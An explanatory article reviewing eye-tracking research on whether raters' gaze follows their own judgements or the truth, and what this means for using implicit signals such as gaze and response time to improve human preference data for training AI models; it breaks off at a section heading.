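# Do eye movements during human judgements track what raters believe or what is true, and what follows for implicit signals about AI outputs

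## Forced choices, eye tracking and human ratings of AI outputs

Companies that build AI systems pay people to compare outputs. A rater sees two answers to the same question, or two pictures made from the same description, and picks the better one. Developers use many such choices to train and rank models. Psychologists have run the same kind of test since the nineteenth century, and many have also recorded where people look while they choose. People tend to look longer at the option they end up picking. Some AI researchers now propose recording raters' gaze, mouse movement and response time too, hoping to learn more from each comparison. How much they can learn depends on whether those signals track what the rater believes or what is true.

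### Picking one of two

In a two-alternative forced choice, a person sees two options and must pick one, even when unsure. The method goes back to Gustav Fechner, the German founder of psychophysics, the measurement of sensation. Forcing a choice keeps a person's caution from affecting the results. Suppose a researcher wants to find the dimmest light someone can see. If the researcher shows one faint light at a time and asks "did you see it?", a cautious person can honestly answer no every time, and the results reflect caution as much as eyesight. If instead the light appears at random in the top or bottom half of the screen and the person has to pick a half, someone who sees nothing will be right about half the time. Anyone who is reliably right more often has detected something, even if they insist they were guessing.

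Forced choices still leave some bias. *The paired A–Not A design within signal detection theory* distinguishes the bias in single-item tests, which favours one answer such as "no", from the bias in forced choices, which favours one position such as the left. Experimenters usually randomise which option goes on which side so that position bias is not mistaken for a preference between the options. Answers also depend on what came just before. *The Role of Response Bias in Perceptual Learning* quotes an old observation that people tend to avoid the alternative on which they have just been correct.

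The graphics Turing test, which McGuigan proposed in *Graphics Turing Test*, applies this kind of discrimination to computer imagery. A computer-generated scene passes if a person cannot tell it from reality better than by random guessing. In the original version, the person interacts with a single scene, for instance by steering a robotic arm that may be real or simulated. Later experimenters showed a real and an artificial clip side by side and asked which looked more natural. Knopp, Auras and colleagues (2025), in *Reading Decisions from Gaze Direction during Graphics Turing Test of Gait Animation*, analysed gaze recordings from a test of this kind that used animations of people walking. Because the experimenter knows which clip in each pair is real, researchers can compare gaze with both the viewer's choice and the correct answer.

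### What an eye tracker records

Many times a second, an eye tracker estimates where a person is looking. A tracker on a desk reports a position on the screen, while a tracker in a pair of glasses reports a position in the video from a camera on the same glasses. The position in the video changes whenever the head turns, even if the person keeps looking at the same spot. Hessels, Niehorster and colleagues (2018) warn in *Is the eye-movement field confused about fixations and saccades?* that software that treats the two kinds of recording alike can produce numbers that look comparable but are not.

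In reading, the eyes pause on one spot, usually for 200 to 300 milliseconds, and then jump to the next. The pause is called a fixation and the jump a saccade, which can reach 500 degrees per second. An eye tracker records only a stream of positions, so researchers need a rule for dividing that stream into fixations. *Gaze Patterns Predict Preference and Confidence in Pairwise AI Image Evaluation* (Papadopoulos, Navaneethan and colleagues, 2026) counted a fixation whenever gaze stayed within one degree of visual angle for at least 100 milliseconds. A different rule would give different counts, and there is no agreed standard. Hessels and colleagues surveyed 124 eye-movement researchers and found that they held a wide variety of definitions.

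Most of the other measures are sums or counts based on fixations. Dwell time is the total time the eyes rest on one option or region. Researchers also count how often the eyes return to an option and how often they switch between the two options. The last fixation is the one on the option a person is looking at just before answering, or at the end of a timed display. Researchers pay special attention to it because gaze often drifts towards the eventually chosen option in the last second or so, a pattern psychologists call the gaze cascade.

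Many trackers also measure the pupil, whose diameter ranges from roughly 2 to 8 millimetres. According to Mathôt (2018), in *Pupillometry*, it shrinks in bright light and when the eyes focus on something near, and widens with arousal and mental effort. It also tends to grow as a decision becomes more uncertain, according to *Boundary updating as a source of history effect on decision uncertainty*. But pupil size is difficult to use as a gauge of hesitation because light affects it far more than thought does. Mathôt puts the influence of attention and interpretation on the light response at under 1% to about 5% of pupil size, so a rater who looks from a dark picture to a bright one may show a bigger change than a rater in doubt.

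An implicit signal is anything a developer records from a rater besides the judgement the developer asked for, such as gaze, pupil size, mouse path or response time. The requested judgement is the explicit label.

### Truth, decision, belief and taste

Suppose a rater compares two chatbot answers about the history of the Suez Canal. Answer A is beautifully written and gives 1859 as the year the canal opened, without hedging. Answer B is clumsily written but gives the correct year, 1869. Digging began in 1859. The rater reads both, spends a little longer on A, and picks A.

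The ground truth is the correct answer regardless of what the rater thinks, here the year 1869. The decision is the answer the rater gives, here A. Belief is what the rater thinks is true. Nobody observes it directly, so an experimenter has to infer it from the decision and the rater's stated confidence. That inference is shaky here because different beliefs can lead to the same label. The rater may think the canal opened in 1859, or may have no opinion about the year and simply like the prose. The rater may also half remember 1869, feel a moment's doubt, and pick A anyway because the instructions asked for the better answer overall.

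The difference between a decision and a belief is clearest when people must choose without knowing the answer. A viewer who cannot tell a filmed walker from a synthetic one still has to press a key, even without a firm belief about which kind it is.

Judgements of taste are different again because they have no ground truth. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compares two chatbot poems about an optimistic goldfish with the question of who is president of the United States. The question has a right answer, but a reader's preference for one poem, however strong and sincere, is neither correct nor incorrect. Most comparisons of chatbot answers involve both fact and taste. In the Suez pair, for example, it makes sense to ask whether the rater's eyes track the truth about the date, but not about the prose.

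*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) compared the errors that crowdworkers marked in model answers with those that more expert annotators marked. The crowdworkers underestimated the rate of factual errors, and underestimated it further when the answers had an assertive tone.

### How choices train a model

A reward model is a model that learns from human preferences to score AI outputs, and developers use the scores to train another model. The usual version, as Lambert explains, rests on the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons. Each answer gets a score r, and the probability that a rater prefers A to B depends only on the difference between the scores:

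P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% probability of being preferred, and a 2-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's probability to about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. For each pair, it minimises −log P(chosen preferred to rejected), which is large when the model scores the rejected answer higher and close to zero when it scores the chosen answer much higher.

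In the Suez case, training therefore raises A's score and lowers B's, and the formula does not take the date into account. If enough raters choose this way, the reward model learns to give confident prose higher scores regardless of the year it states. Lambert notes more generally that the chosen answer is often incorrect, since it only had to do better than the alternative on the screen, and both may be wrong.

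In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers start with a language model that can already follow instructions, collect human comparisons of its answers, and train a reward model on them. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to score higher. A penalty discourages the language model from drifting too far from its starting point, because the scores are reliable only for answers similar to those the raters saw.

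*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method, DPO, that trains the language model directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model. DPO raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, relative to a reference copy of the model. It makes the largest corrections on pairs where the model's current ranking contradicts the rater's choice. DPO keeps the Bradley-Terry assumption, so a false date that a rater liked gets into the model as easily as it would through a separate reward model.

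Preferences are only part of current training. Lambert describes a further stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, for tasks such as mathematics where an automatic check can establish whether the answer is right without a human rater. Human choices matter most for tasks where no such check exists.

### Why developers want more than the label

Ordinary users rarely rate AI responses. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) analysed nine weeks of logs from 372 software developers using a coding assistant at Google, about 36,000 turns of conversation. The developers pressed the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button under a response on 0.6% of turns. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 1–3% of users give such feedback. It also notes that search engines improved by learning from clicks, which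 chatbot conversations rarely produce. According to earlier work reviewed in *Feedback by Design* (2026), the feedback users do give is noisy and skewed towards crude acceptance or rejection.

People do react to answers in other ways. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found some form of feedback in more than half of users' later messages in longer conversations, as complaints, corrections or requests to try again. Gaze and mouse movement could provide feedback without any typing. Chang and colleagues recorded both about ten times a second, using ordinary webcams for gaze, while people questioned chatbots and compared the replies.

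Another complaint about binary labels is that they hide hesitation. Papadopoulos and colleagues observe that the same label can come from confident deliberation or from guesswork. A rater who agonised over the two Suez answers and one who barely read them would contribute identical data if they chose the same answer. Some developers ask raters how strongly they prefer an answer, on scales of up to eight points, but Lambert notes that they have then reduced the ratings to a binary signal to train the reward model.

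Collecting more feedback, or recording raters' hesitation along with it, would still not reveal the false date by itself. Nam and colleagues propose inferring satisfaction from the tone of users' messages. They concede that their scores reflect the user's perception and that a user may be satisfied with a plausible but subtly incorrect answer, a concern that also applies to gaze.

### Measuring what a signal adds

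Mutual information puts the worry into numbers. It is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, and its unit is the bit:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

H(X) is the entropy of X, the uncertainty about X before Y is known. It equals the negative sum of each outcome's probability times the base-2 logarithm of that probability. H(X | Y) is the average uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known.

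A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. A friend who sees the coin and always reports it correctly removes all the uncertainty, so the report carries one bit about the toss. A friend who answers without looking provides zero bits. A friend who looks but gets one toss in ten wrong provides only about 0.53 bits, despite being 90% accurate. No signal can carry more than one bit about which of two options is right.

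Suppose the careless friend writes the result on a note, and a second person, who never saw the coin, copies the note with one error in ten. The copy matches the coin 82% of the time and carries about 0.32 bits about the toss. But it adds no information about the toss for anyone who already has the note, because the copier learned about the coin only from the note. Gaze might relate to a rater's answer in the same way. It could correlate with the truth only because raters are often right and look at the option they choose.

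The exact question, then, is whether an implicit signal carries any information about the truth that the rater's answer does not already carry. If T is the truth, D the decision and S the signal, it asks whether

I(T; S | D) = H(T | D) − H(T | D, S)

is greater than zero. For the Suez example, one would gather all the occasions on which raters picked the fluent answer and check whether their eyes behaved differently when its date was false.

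Research findings lend support to three views. One is that gaze follows the rater's judgement, so it adds little or no information about the truth if a developer already has the rater's answer. A competing view is that implicit signals contain information the rater doesn't report, as when someone looks longer at an error but doesn't reflect it in their answer. The third is that implicit signals are useful evidence of what raters prefer and how sure they are, regardless of whether they track the truth.

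## The view that gaze follows the rater's judgement

A false date or a synthetic walk can steer a person's eyes only if their visual system picks something up from it, and their judgement depends on that same visual system. If someone looks at a fake and finds nothing wrong with it, it is hard to see what would draw their eyes to the flaw. Their gaze instead follows the judgement as it forms, since people look at the options they are considering and return to the one they are inclined to pick. On this view, gaze reflects the rater's judgement and adds no independent evidence about what is true.

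The argument has a gap, because an early stage of vision could move the eyes without affecting the answer. Researchers can test whether this happens by studying cases in which people answer wrongly. If gaze only follows judgement, people who mistake a fake for the real thing should look at it the way people look at real things.

### Two walkers side by side

Knopp and colleagues used recordings from an earlier experiment that tested how complex a model of human movement has to be before people accept its output as natural. Each trial began with a central cross shown for 0.75 seconds, and then two animated figures walked side by side for 3.5 seconds. One figure reproduced a real person's movements, recorded by motion capture. The other followed a program that had learned basic movement components from such recordings and recombined them to approximate the same walk. After the figures disappeared,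 participants pressed an arrow key to indicate which side had shown the more natural movement. The experimenters varied the type and complexity of the program, so some synthetic walks were much harder to spot than others. Nine participants wore eye-tracking glasses and completed 643 trials each, close to 5,800 in all.

Because the glasses recorded gaze as a position in a moving video, the researchers first had to find the walkers in it. They labelled the corners of the display and 15 points on each walker by hand in 165 frames, then trained a neural network to find the same points in the other frames. Its average error was about three pixels. The walkers were roughly 16 degrees of visual angle apart, and the researchers counted any eye movement faster than 100 degrees per second as a jump between them.

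For each trial they calculated several gaze features: how long the viewer looked at each figure, how many times the eyes jumped between them, which figure the viewer looked at first and last, and how the viewer divided the time between upper and lower bodies. In one trial that the paper plots, a participant looked left, switched quickly to the right-hand figure and ran her eyes up and down its body, went back to the left figure and followed it smoothly, and finished on the right. She chose the left figure, which was synthetic, so her last fixation matched the truth and not her choice. Across thousands of trials, the last fixation tended to match the viewer's choice rather than the truth.

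To measure it, the researchers used logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of features into a probability:

P(viewer chose right) = 1 / (1 + e^−(α + β₁y₁ + β₂y₂ + …))

Each y is a gaze feature, each β is its regression weight, and α captures any general leaning to one side. The regression uses the same curve that a reward model uses to turn a difference in scores into a probability. The researchers used the regression's probabilities to calculate how uncertain the choice remained once the gaze features were known, and from that they calculated the mutual information between gaze and choice.

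Knopp and colleagues repeated the calculation for three outcomes: the side the viewer chose, the side on which the motion-captured walker had appeared, and whether the viewer had answered correctly. For all nine participants, gaze shared more information with the choice than with the true side. The researchers analysed each person separately, so this result amounts to nine small replications and is stronger evidence than the number of participants suggests. They could not distinguish the information gaze shared with correctness from zero.

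They also tested which features mattered by removing one at a time and comparing how well the reduced model accounted for the choices. The comparison penalised features that added complexity without helping. Removing the last fixation worsened the model most for every participant. Looking time mattered for four of the nine, and the first fixation for two. Including the number of jumps and the division between upper and lower body made the model slightly worse. The first fixation may have been uninformative because the walkers moved across the screen, so one of them started closer to the central cross. The researchers suspect that viewers looked at the nearer one first to save effort.

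Earlier work with faces suggested that the last look agrees with the choice more often when the choice is difficult. Knopp and colleagues tested this, using the numerical difference between the synthetic walk and the real one as a proxy for difficulty. The probability of this effect was above 0.9 for three participants, below 0.13 for two, and in between for the other four. The link between last look and choice was solid, whether the look helps form the choice or only reflects it, but the evidence that the link depends on difficulty was mixed.

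The researchers propose that gaze relates to the true answer only through the viewer's decision. Their results fit this proposal but don't quite establish it. Gaze carries more information about the choice than about the truth, but part of that gap is arithmetic, because a signal that follows an imperfect choice has to match the truth less closely than it matches the choice. The missing link between gaze and correctness is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of the features record left and right, which makes them poorly suited to finding errors. Suppose people who choose wrongly tend to glance last at the figure they reject. That figure is on the left in some trials and on the right in others, so knowing that the last glance went left doesn't help determine whether the answer was correct. A researcher would have to record whether the last glance went to the chosen figure or the rejected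 one.

The number of jumps does not have this problem. A hesitant viewer might switch back and forth more often, whichever side is correct. Knopp and colleagues were surprised to find no such effect. They suggest that the fixed 3.5-second display may explain this, since a viewer in doubt could not take extra time to compare.

Their main caveat is that the on-screen question, which asks for the "more natural" movement, leaves plenty of room for interpretation. A viewer could correctly suspect that the smoother walk came from a computer and still find it more natural. That viewer has made no mistake about which walker is real, so there is no reason for the eyes to single out the motion-captured one. The comparison of the two Suez answers has the same ambiguity.

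### Videos that viewers took for real

*Eye Tracking and AI-Generated Content* (Resulbegoviq, Hlebec and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 23 studies with a total of 778 participants and found no gaze pattern that held across text, images and video. People sometimes inspected AI material more closely and sometimes paid it less attention. The reviewers stress that where content actually comes from and where viewers think it comes from are separate, and that a difference in gaze may reflect either.

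Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *How do people watch AI-generated videos of physical scenes?*, separated the two. They took 40 real clips, half from a set of filmed physics demonstrations and half from a stock library, and used Google's Veo 3.1 to make an AI counterpart of each from a text description and a frame of the original. All the clips lasted five seconds, and none of the videos showed an identifiable person. Forty participants first watched 20 videos and described each in a sentence, then watched another 20 and judged whether each was AI-generated. Nobody saw both versions of the same scene.

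The viewers judged 66.4% of the videos correctly on average, and 36 of the 40 did better than chance. Accuracy was higher on the physics clips (70.8%) than on the stock footage (62.0%). Shi and colleagues compared five measures: the number of fixations, their duration, the size of the jumps between them, the total distance the eyes travelled, and pupil size. They found almost no significant differences between real and AI-generated videos in either task. The one difference they found between verdicts was that viewers made more fixations on AI videos they judged real than on AI videos they recognised as AI (p < 0.01).

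Shi and colleagues conclude that perception matters more than reality when the truth is visually ambiguous. The evidence that perception matters comes from only one of the five measures, and only for AI-generated videos. Viewers mistook an AI video for a real one in 18.1% of their judgements, or about 145 cases, fewer than four per person. The paper's main comparisons involve at least twenty statistical tests, enough to produce about one result below p = 0.05 by chance, though a result below 0.01 is less likely to be due to chance.

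The comparison also has a logical problem if every video in it is AI-generated, because everyone who answers "real" is then wrong. The extra fixations could accompany either believing that a video is real or making a mistake. Comparing AI videos judged real with real videos judged real would separate the two. If gaze is the same in both cases, it follows the verdict. If it differs, it contains information about the truth that the verdict lacks. Shi and colleagues suggest that the mistaken viewers kept scanning for flaws and accepted the video when they found none, which is compatible with either explanation.

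One measure did differ with the truth, as viewers' pupils were larger for AI videos than for real ones during the detection task (p < 0.05). This could mean the AI videos took more effort to assess even though viewers often failed to identify them, which would count against the view that gaze reflects only judgement. But Shi and colleagues did not control the videos' brightness, and slightly darker AI videos would be enough to explain the difference.

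The researchers also examined where people looked in a few sample videos. In one, an orange ball rolls quickly from left to right while a tennis ball nearby gradually turns from green to brown. The colour change is the generator's mistake. Viewers who identified the video as AI-generated looked more at the tennis ball, and those who took it for real looked more at other parts of the scene. The successful viewers were looking at a feature that exists only because the video is fake, which a count of fixations over the whole screen would not reveal. But where they looked also matched their answers. The example doesn't include anyone who stared at the changing ball and still called the video real, which would show that gaze can reflect an error missing from the viewer's judgement. It is also an illustration chosen from 40 AI videos, with no statistical test behind it.

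With AI videos, people made shorter fixations and larger jumps when trying to detect fakes than when watching to understand, as though sampling the whole scene. Within the detection task, the 25 participants who described a logical strategy, such as checking whether objects obeyed physical laws, made more fixations and smaller jumps than the 15 who relied on a general impression. Detection always came second, so practice or tiredness may explain some of the difference between tasks. Still, people's gaze reflected what they were trying to do more readily than whether the video was real.

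### Suspicious faces and futuristic cars

*Analysis of Human Perception in Distinguishing Real and AI-Generated Faces* (Huang, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues, 2024) shows how easily raters' judgements and the truth can be confounded. Twenty participants each saw 180 photographs of real people and 180 faces generated by StyleGAN3, which newer image models have long since overtaken. The faces appeared one at a time, and participants pressed a key to call each one real or fake. They were right about 77% of the time, so their judgements usually matched the truth.

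Participants made more and longer fixations, spread over a larger area, on faces they called fake than on faces they called real. But when Huang and colleagues grouped the same images by whether they were actually real or generated, they found that participants had looked more at the real faces. Longer looking was therefore a sign that participants suspected a face, but anyone using it to detect generated faces would have tended to pick real ones.

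This seems to fit the view that gaze follows judgement, but the four combinations of truth and answer complicate matters. Real faces that participants wrongly called fake received the most looking on every measure, while generated faces that they correctly called fake received the fewest fixations. Gaze therefore differed between right and wrong judgements even when participants gave the same answer, which is the kind of difference the Suez test requires.

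This result need not mean that the participants' eyes detected anything the participants missed. Huang and colleagues think some of the generated faces were so poor that people dismissed them at a glance. Reaction times followed the same order, longest for real faces called fake and shortest for generated faces called fake. Hard cases take longer and produce more mistakes, so long looking can predict a mistake merely because it accompanies difficulty. Reaction times might therefore have been as informative as gaze. Even so, the result rules out the strictest version of the view for this task, in which gaze adds no information about the truth once the rater's answer is known. Gaze may add only information about how difficult the judgement was.

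People's mistakes are not always a matter of difficulty. Sometimes most people make the same one, as in an experiment by de Winter, Pfeifer and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Midjourney-Generated Images*. They showed 255 engineering students pairs of pictures, one a photograph and the other a product of the image generator Midjourney, and asked them to pick the generated one as fast as possible. The pictures showed cars and buildings in either ordinary or futuristic designs. Accuracy depended heavily on which picture was the futuristic one:

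| Generated picture | Real picture | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Futuristic | Ordinary | 91.3% |
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 75.8% |
| Futuristic | Futuristic | 70.6% |
| Ordinary | Futuristic | 55.4% |

The students appear to have treated a futuristic look as a sign of artificiality. This worked well when the generated picture was the futuristic one but badly otherwise. In one pair, which matched a generated ordinary building with a real futuristic one, only 42.6% chose correctly. If gaze follows judgement, collecting it from more raters would not help with a pair like this. Averaging tends to cancel out errors that differ from person to person, but it would not remove a shared misconception, which would also appear in the gaze data.

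It is unknown whether the students' gaze followed their judgements, because De Winter and colleagues did not sort the gaze data by the student's answer. They recorded eye movements for 241 of the students, but reported only which picture each student looked at first and maps of where gaze landed within pictures. Students strongly tended to look left first. With the generated picture on either side, they looked at it first more often when it was futuristic and its partner ordinary than when it was ordinary and its partner futuristic. The figures were 87.7% and 78.0% with the generated picture on the left, and 25.3% and 17.9% with it on the right.

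If the first look always went to one of the two pictures, the same numbers also give the results for real futuristic pictures. When a futuristic picture was paired with an ordinary one and shown on the left, it attracted the first look on 87.7% of trials if it was generated and about 82% if it was real. On the right, the figures were 25.3% and about 22%. Averaged over the two sides, both kinds exceed the 50% expected from viewers with no preference, so the object's design seems to have drawn the eye whether or not the picture was real. The generated pictures had a small advantage, perhaps because, as the researchers note, they tended to have higher contrast and more detailed textures. These students took about two seconds to decide, and the first look came early in that time, so it is better evidence of what catches the eye than of what a person has concluded.

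### Real faces with a false label

In all these experiments, participants formed their own opinions, and the images they judged fake differed from the ones they judged real. A cleaner test would keep the image the same and change only what people believe about it. Eiserbeck, Maier and colleagues (2023) did this in *Deepfake smiles matter less*, but they measured electrical activity in the brain rather than gaze.

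The researchers told 30 participants that they would see a mixture of real and computer-generated faces and played them a video about how such faces are made. The word "REAL" or "FAKE" appeared on the screen before each face, but every face was a photograph of an existing person. The researchers rotated the labels across participants, so the same smiling photograph was labelled "REAL" for some and "FAKE" for others. Participants rated how positive or negative each expression was on a scale of about 100 points while scalp electrodes recorded their brain activity.

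The label made no significant difference to ratings of angry or neutral faces. Smiling faces, however, received an average rating of 73.1 when labelled "fake" and 75.0 when labelled "real", a small difference, and participants took about 77 milliseconds longer to rate the supposedly fake smiles. The pictures were the same under both labels, so belief alone changed both the ratings and the response times. Response time is an implicit signal that an AI developer could easily record.

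The brain recordings are harder to interpret. Smiling and neutral faces normally produce slightly different electrical responses within the first few hundred milliseconds. Eiserbeck and colleagues found such differences in three early responses when participants thought the faces were real, but in none of the three when they thought the faces were fake. A later response, which researchers associate with evaluation, showed the opposite pattern. This pattern alone does not show that belief changes how people see a smile from the outset, because finding an effect in one condition and not in another does not show that the two conditions differ. In the earliest response, the gap between smiling and neutral faces was 0.51 microvolts under the "real" label and 0.40 under the "fake" one. Both results were close to the threshold for statistical significance, but only the first met it. When the researchers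 tested directly whether the label changed the effect of a smile, no brain measure gave a significant result. They acknowledge that this weakens their conclusions about the brain and say that the ratings are firmer evidence.

The experiment shows that belief can influence an implicit signal while the truth stays fixed. To find out whether the truth can also influence a signal while belief stays fixed, researchers need errors that people look at but fail to notice, which are easiest to find in text.

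### Errors that readers miss

Readers miss many mistakes that they know enough to catch. Bohan (2007), in *Depth of Processing and Semantic Anomalies*, reports that nearly 90% of people who were asked "Can a man marry his widow's sister?" answered yes, even though a man who has a widow is dead. The words fit the topic of marriage so well that people don't work out their combined meaning.

Bohan used such mistakes to test whether the eyes react to an error that the reader misses. In the main experiment, 28 students read short passages while a tracker recorded their gaze every millisecond. In one passage, armed hijackers force a jumbo jet to land in Canada, and the authorities negotiate "with the scared and desperate hostages" when they should be negotiating with the hijackers. A control version replaced "negotiated" with "communicated", which made the sentence sensible without changing the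 critical word, "hostages". Students read for comprehension, answered a question about each passage, and knocked on the table if they noticed something wrong. Afterwards, a multiple-choice test confirmed that they knew the relevant facts, such as whom the authorities negotiate with in a hijacking.

The students noticed 49.7% of the errors, an almost even split that allowed Bohan to compare noticed errors, missed errors and sensible passages:

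| Measure | Error noticed | Error missed | No error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total time on the critical word | 718 ms | 443 ms | 558 ms |
| Jumps back from the words just after it | 42% | 27% | 21% |
| Time from reaching those words to moving past them, with any rereading | 1,591 ms | 1,228 ms | 1,263 ms |
| Returns to the words just before it | 63% | 40% | 46% |

When students noticed an error, they slowed down and went back. When they missed one, they read much as they did when there was no error, and Bohan found no statistically detectable disruption. The few differences Bohan did find were in the opposite direction. Students who missed an error had made slightly shorter first fixations on the words leading up to it, 237 milliseconds against 265, which might mean that they were reading less carefully. Bohan considers that result too patchy to rely on. Bohan and Sanford (2008) published the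 work in *Semantic anomalies at the borderline of consciousness* and concluded that disruption occurred only when readers also reported the error.

Failing to find a disruption for missed errors does not prove there was none, so Bohan calculated how likely the experiment was to detect one as large as the disruption that accompanied noticed errors. For the most reliable measures, the probability was about 95% or higher, and the measurements for missed errors were, if anything, less noisy. This is a good argument against a disruption of that size, but a weaker one against a small disruption.

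Two recent experiments could detect much smaller effects. *Agreement Errors Disrupt Eye Movements in Reading Only When They Are Detected* (Staub, Wolf and Dillon, 2026) used a grammatical error that is easy to overlook, as in "The editor of the magazines are reviewing the articles before publication." The verb should be "is", but the nearby plural "magazines" makes "are" sound acceptable. The correct version began with "The editors of the magazines", so the verb and everything after it were identical in both. In the first experiment, 77 students read 20 sentences of each kind among many ordinary ones. After a sentence disappeared, they answered either a comprehension question or "Was there anything wrong with that sentence?" They didn't know in advance which it would be, which kept their reading fairly natural.

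The students missed most of the errors during normal reading, rejecting only 21.7% of the faulty sentences, compared with 8.5% of the correct ones. But when the researchers later gave 28 of the students one of the faulty sentences on paper and asked whether it was grammatical, 20 identified the problem.

Students spent about 746 milliseconds longer reading faulty sentences they rejected than faulty sentences they accepted. They spent no longer overall on accepted faulty sentences than on accepted correct ones. Around the verb, however, students who missed the error spent roughly 20 milliseconds longer than students reading the correct version. Taken alone, that small difference would be evidence that eye movements can reflect an error the reader does not report.

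Staub and colleagues offer a simpler explanation. People read unexpected words more slowly, whether or not the words are wrong, and "are" is less expected after "the editor of the magazines" than after "the editors of the magazines". GPT-2, an early language model, gives it a probability of 0.3% in the first case and 4.6% in the second. Once the researchers accounted for this difference, missed errors did not slow reading any further. In the second experiment, they added blatant errors, such as "the ships was used", to make readers more suspicious. Students then rejected 35.5% of the subtler faulty sentences, and the conclusion about eye movements held. The researchers' earlier experiments with repeated, missing and swapped words had also found that errors disrupted reading only when readers noticed them.

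The 20 milliseconds matter for anyone hoping to detect false statements from gaze, because a word's predictability doesn't determine whether it is true. In the Suez example, a rater might pause over the correct year because they expected a different one, and read quickly past the wrong year because they expected it. The delay would reflect the rater's expectations about the text. It would indicate an error only where errors were less predictable than correct statements, and fluent answers from a language model are likely to contain errors that sound plausible.

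Bohan's later experiments provide some evidence against the view. In one, longer and more complicated sentences reduced the detection rate to 31%, and this time readers showed signs of disruption when they missed an error. They averaged 2.2 fixations on the critical word, compared with 1.8 in sensible passages, and took 1,183 milliseconds to get past the words that followed, compared with 975. Both differences were significant when Bohan averaged the results by reader but not by passage, so a few unusual passages may have produced them. However, they appeared in places where noticed errors also cause disruption. Bohan calls the evidence slim and says it needs replication. The thesis also cites a 1995 study by Daneman and colleagues of errors that replace a word with another that sounds the same. Eye movements in that study showed disruption even when readers did not press a button to report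 the error.

Readers who are not warned about errors may produce even weaker signals. In another of Bohan's experiments, 21 students read similar passages without knowing that some contained mistakes, and said afterwards which mistakes they had noticed. They claimed to have noticed 39%, though Bohan suspects that hindsight inflated the figure. Even for those passages, the rereading that was clear in the earlier experiments was largely absent. Unreliable memories may partly explain this, since they would have mixed missed errors in with noticed ones. But people who are not looking for mistakes may also react less visibly when they find one. An ordinary chatbot user is closer to that situation than to a laboratory task in which people knock on the table.

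## The view that implicit signals register more than the rater reports

A radiologist reading a chest X-ray is looking for problems, unlike someone skimming a chatbot's answer. Yet radiologists sometimes look straight at a possible tumour for several seconds and then report that the X-ray is clear. Cases like this are the best evidence that a person's gaze can contain information their answer lacks.

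The argument starts from the fact that a yes-or-no answer needs a cut-off. Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 30% chance that a faint shadow is a tumour and decides not to report it. A colleague who noticed nothing would give the same answer. But the first radiologist probably looked at the shadow for longer, and because looking time can take any value, it may reflect some of the suspicion that the answer leaves out.

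This version of the view doesn't require unconscious knowledge, since the radiologist could have mentioned the 30% if asked. A stronger version holds that signals contain information people could not report even when asked. The difference matters to a developer because asking raters about a suspicion they can put into words is usually cheaper than detecting it with an eye tracker.

### Nodules that radiologists look at and miss

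A lung nodule is a small rounded spot that may be an early cancer. In the 1970s, Kundel, Nodine and Carmody recorded where radiologists looked while searching chest X-rays for nodules, and divided the misses into three kinds. Brunyé, Drew and colleagues (2019), in *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation*, give the cut-offs and the results:

| Kind of miss | Where the reader looked | Share of misses |
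|---|---|---|
| Search error | Never within 2.8 degrees of the nodule | about 30% |
| Recognition error | Within 2.8 degrees, for less than 600 ms | about 25% |
| Decision error | Within 2.8 degrees, for more than 600 ms | about 45% |

In about 70% of misses, then, the reader had looked at the nodule. In *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception*, Wu and Wolfe (2019) report similar proportions in various other studies. They take a decision error to mean that the reader knew, "implicitly or explicitly", that the spot deserved attention and then judged it wrongly.

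The cut-off alone can't establish that, because a reader might spend 700 milliseconds near a nodule only because two ribs cross there. A better test is whether readers look longer at the nodules they miss than at healthy tissue they also pass over. Van De Luecht and Reed (2021), in *The cognitive and perceptual processes that affect observer performance*, reviewed 25 eye-tracking studies of nodule detection and found that they often do. When readers correctly passed over a healthy spot, they did so within a second of looking at it 50% to 80% of the time. But they looked at 65% of missed nodules for more than a second, and the average viewing time was 3.1 seconds, excluding missed nodules they never looked at. In one study, whenever readers looked at a spot for more than three seconds and didn't report it, they were wrong.

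This pattern supports the view because looking time adds information about the truth beyond the reader's answer. The reader answers "nothing here" for both kinds of spot, but looking time still helps to tell them apart. Van De Luecht and Reed warn against generalising from the study with the three-second result, but the difference in looking time doesn't depend on that study.

In 1990, Kundel, Nodine and Krupinski showed radiologists the places where their gaze had lingered and let them read the film again. Van De Luecht and Reed report that performance improved by 16%. For the feedback to help, some of the highlighted spots must have been missed nodules that the readers could recognise on a second look. So the gaze record was useful, but the readers could also report what it pointed to. Brunyé and colleagues describe a related finding that supports the idea of a cut-off. Readers who had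 found one nodule could still detect others, but their willingness to report them changed.

We should expect less from gaze elsewhere, partly because readers also look for a long time at healthy spots that they wrongly report as nodules. Van De Luecht and Reed note that these false alarms attract dense clusters of fixations, just as correct detections do. A long look means that a spot resembles a nodule to that reader, which depends only partly on whether it is one. Looking time may therefore do little to separate cancers from false alarms among the spots a reader reports.

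Readers don't always look for long at the nodules they miss, either. In experiments on how expectations affect search, readers who expected many nodules looked for 1.75 seconds at the ones they found and only 0.31 seconds at the ones they missed. When they didn't know how many to expect, they looked at missed nodules for 0.48 seconds. Flagging every spot that a reader looked at for more than a second would not have caught a typical miss in these experiments.

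The samples are also small. Seven of the 17 X-ray studies that Van De Luecht and Reed list had four readers or fewer, including one with a single reader. Feedback about gaze has had mixed results since 1990, and Wu and Wolfe cite two experiments from 2017 in which it did not help people search.

Finally, a nodule is a small object in a particular place, so it is easy to tell whether someone looked at it and for how long. A person judging whether a walk looks natural, or whether one essay is better than another, often has no such spot to look at.

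### Pointing to the wrong place while looking at the right one

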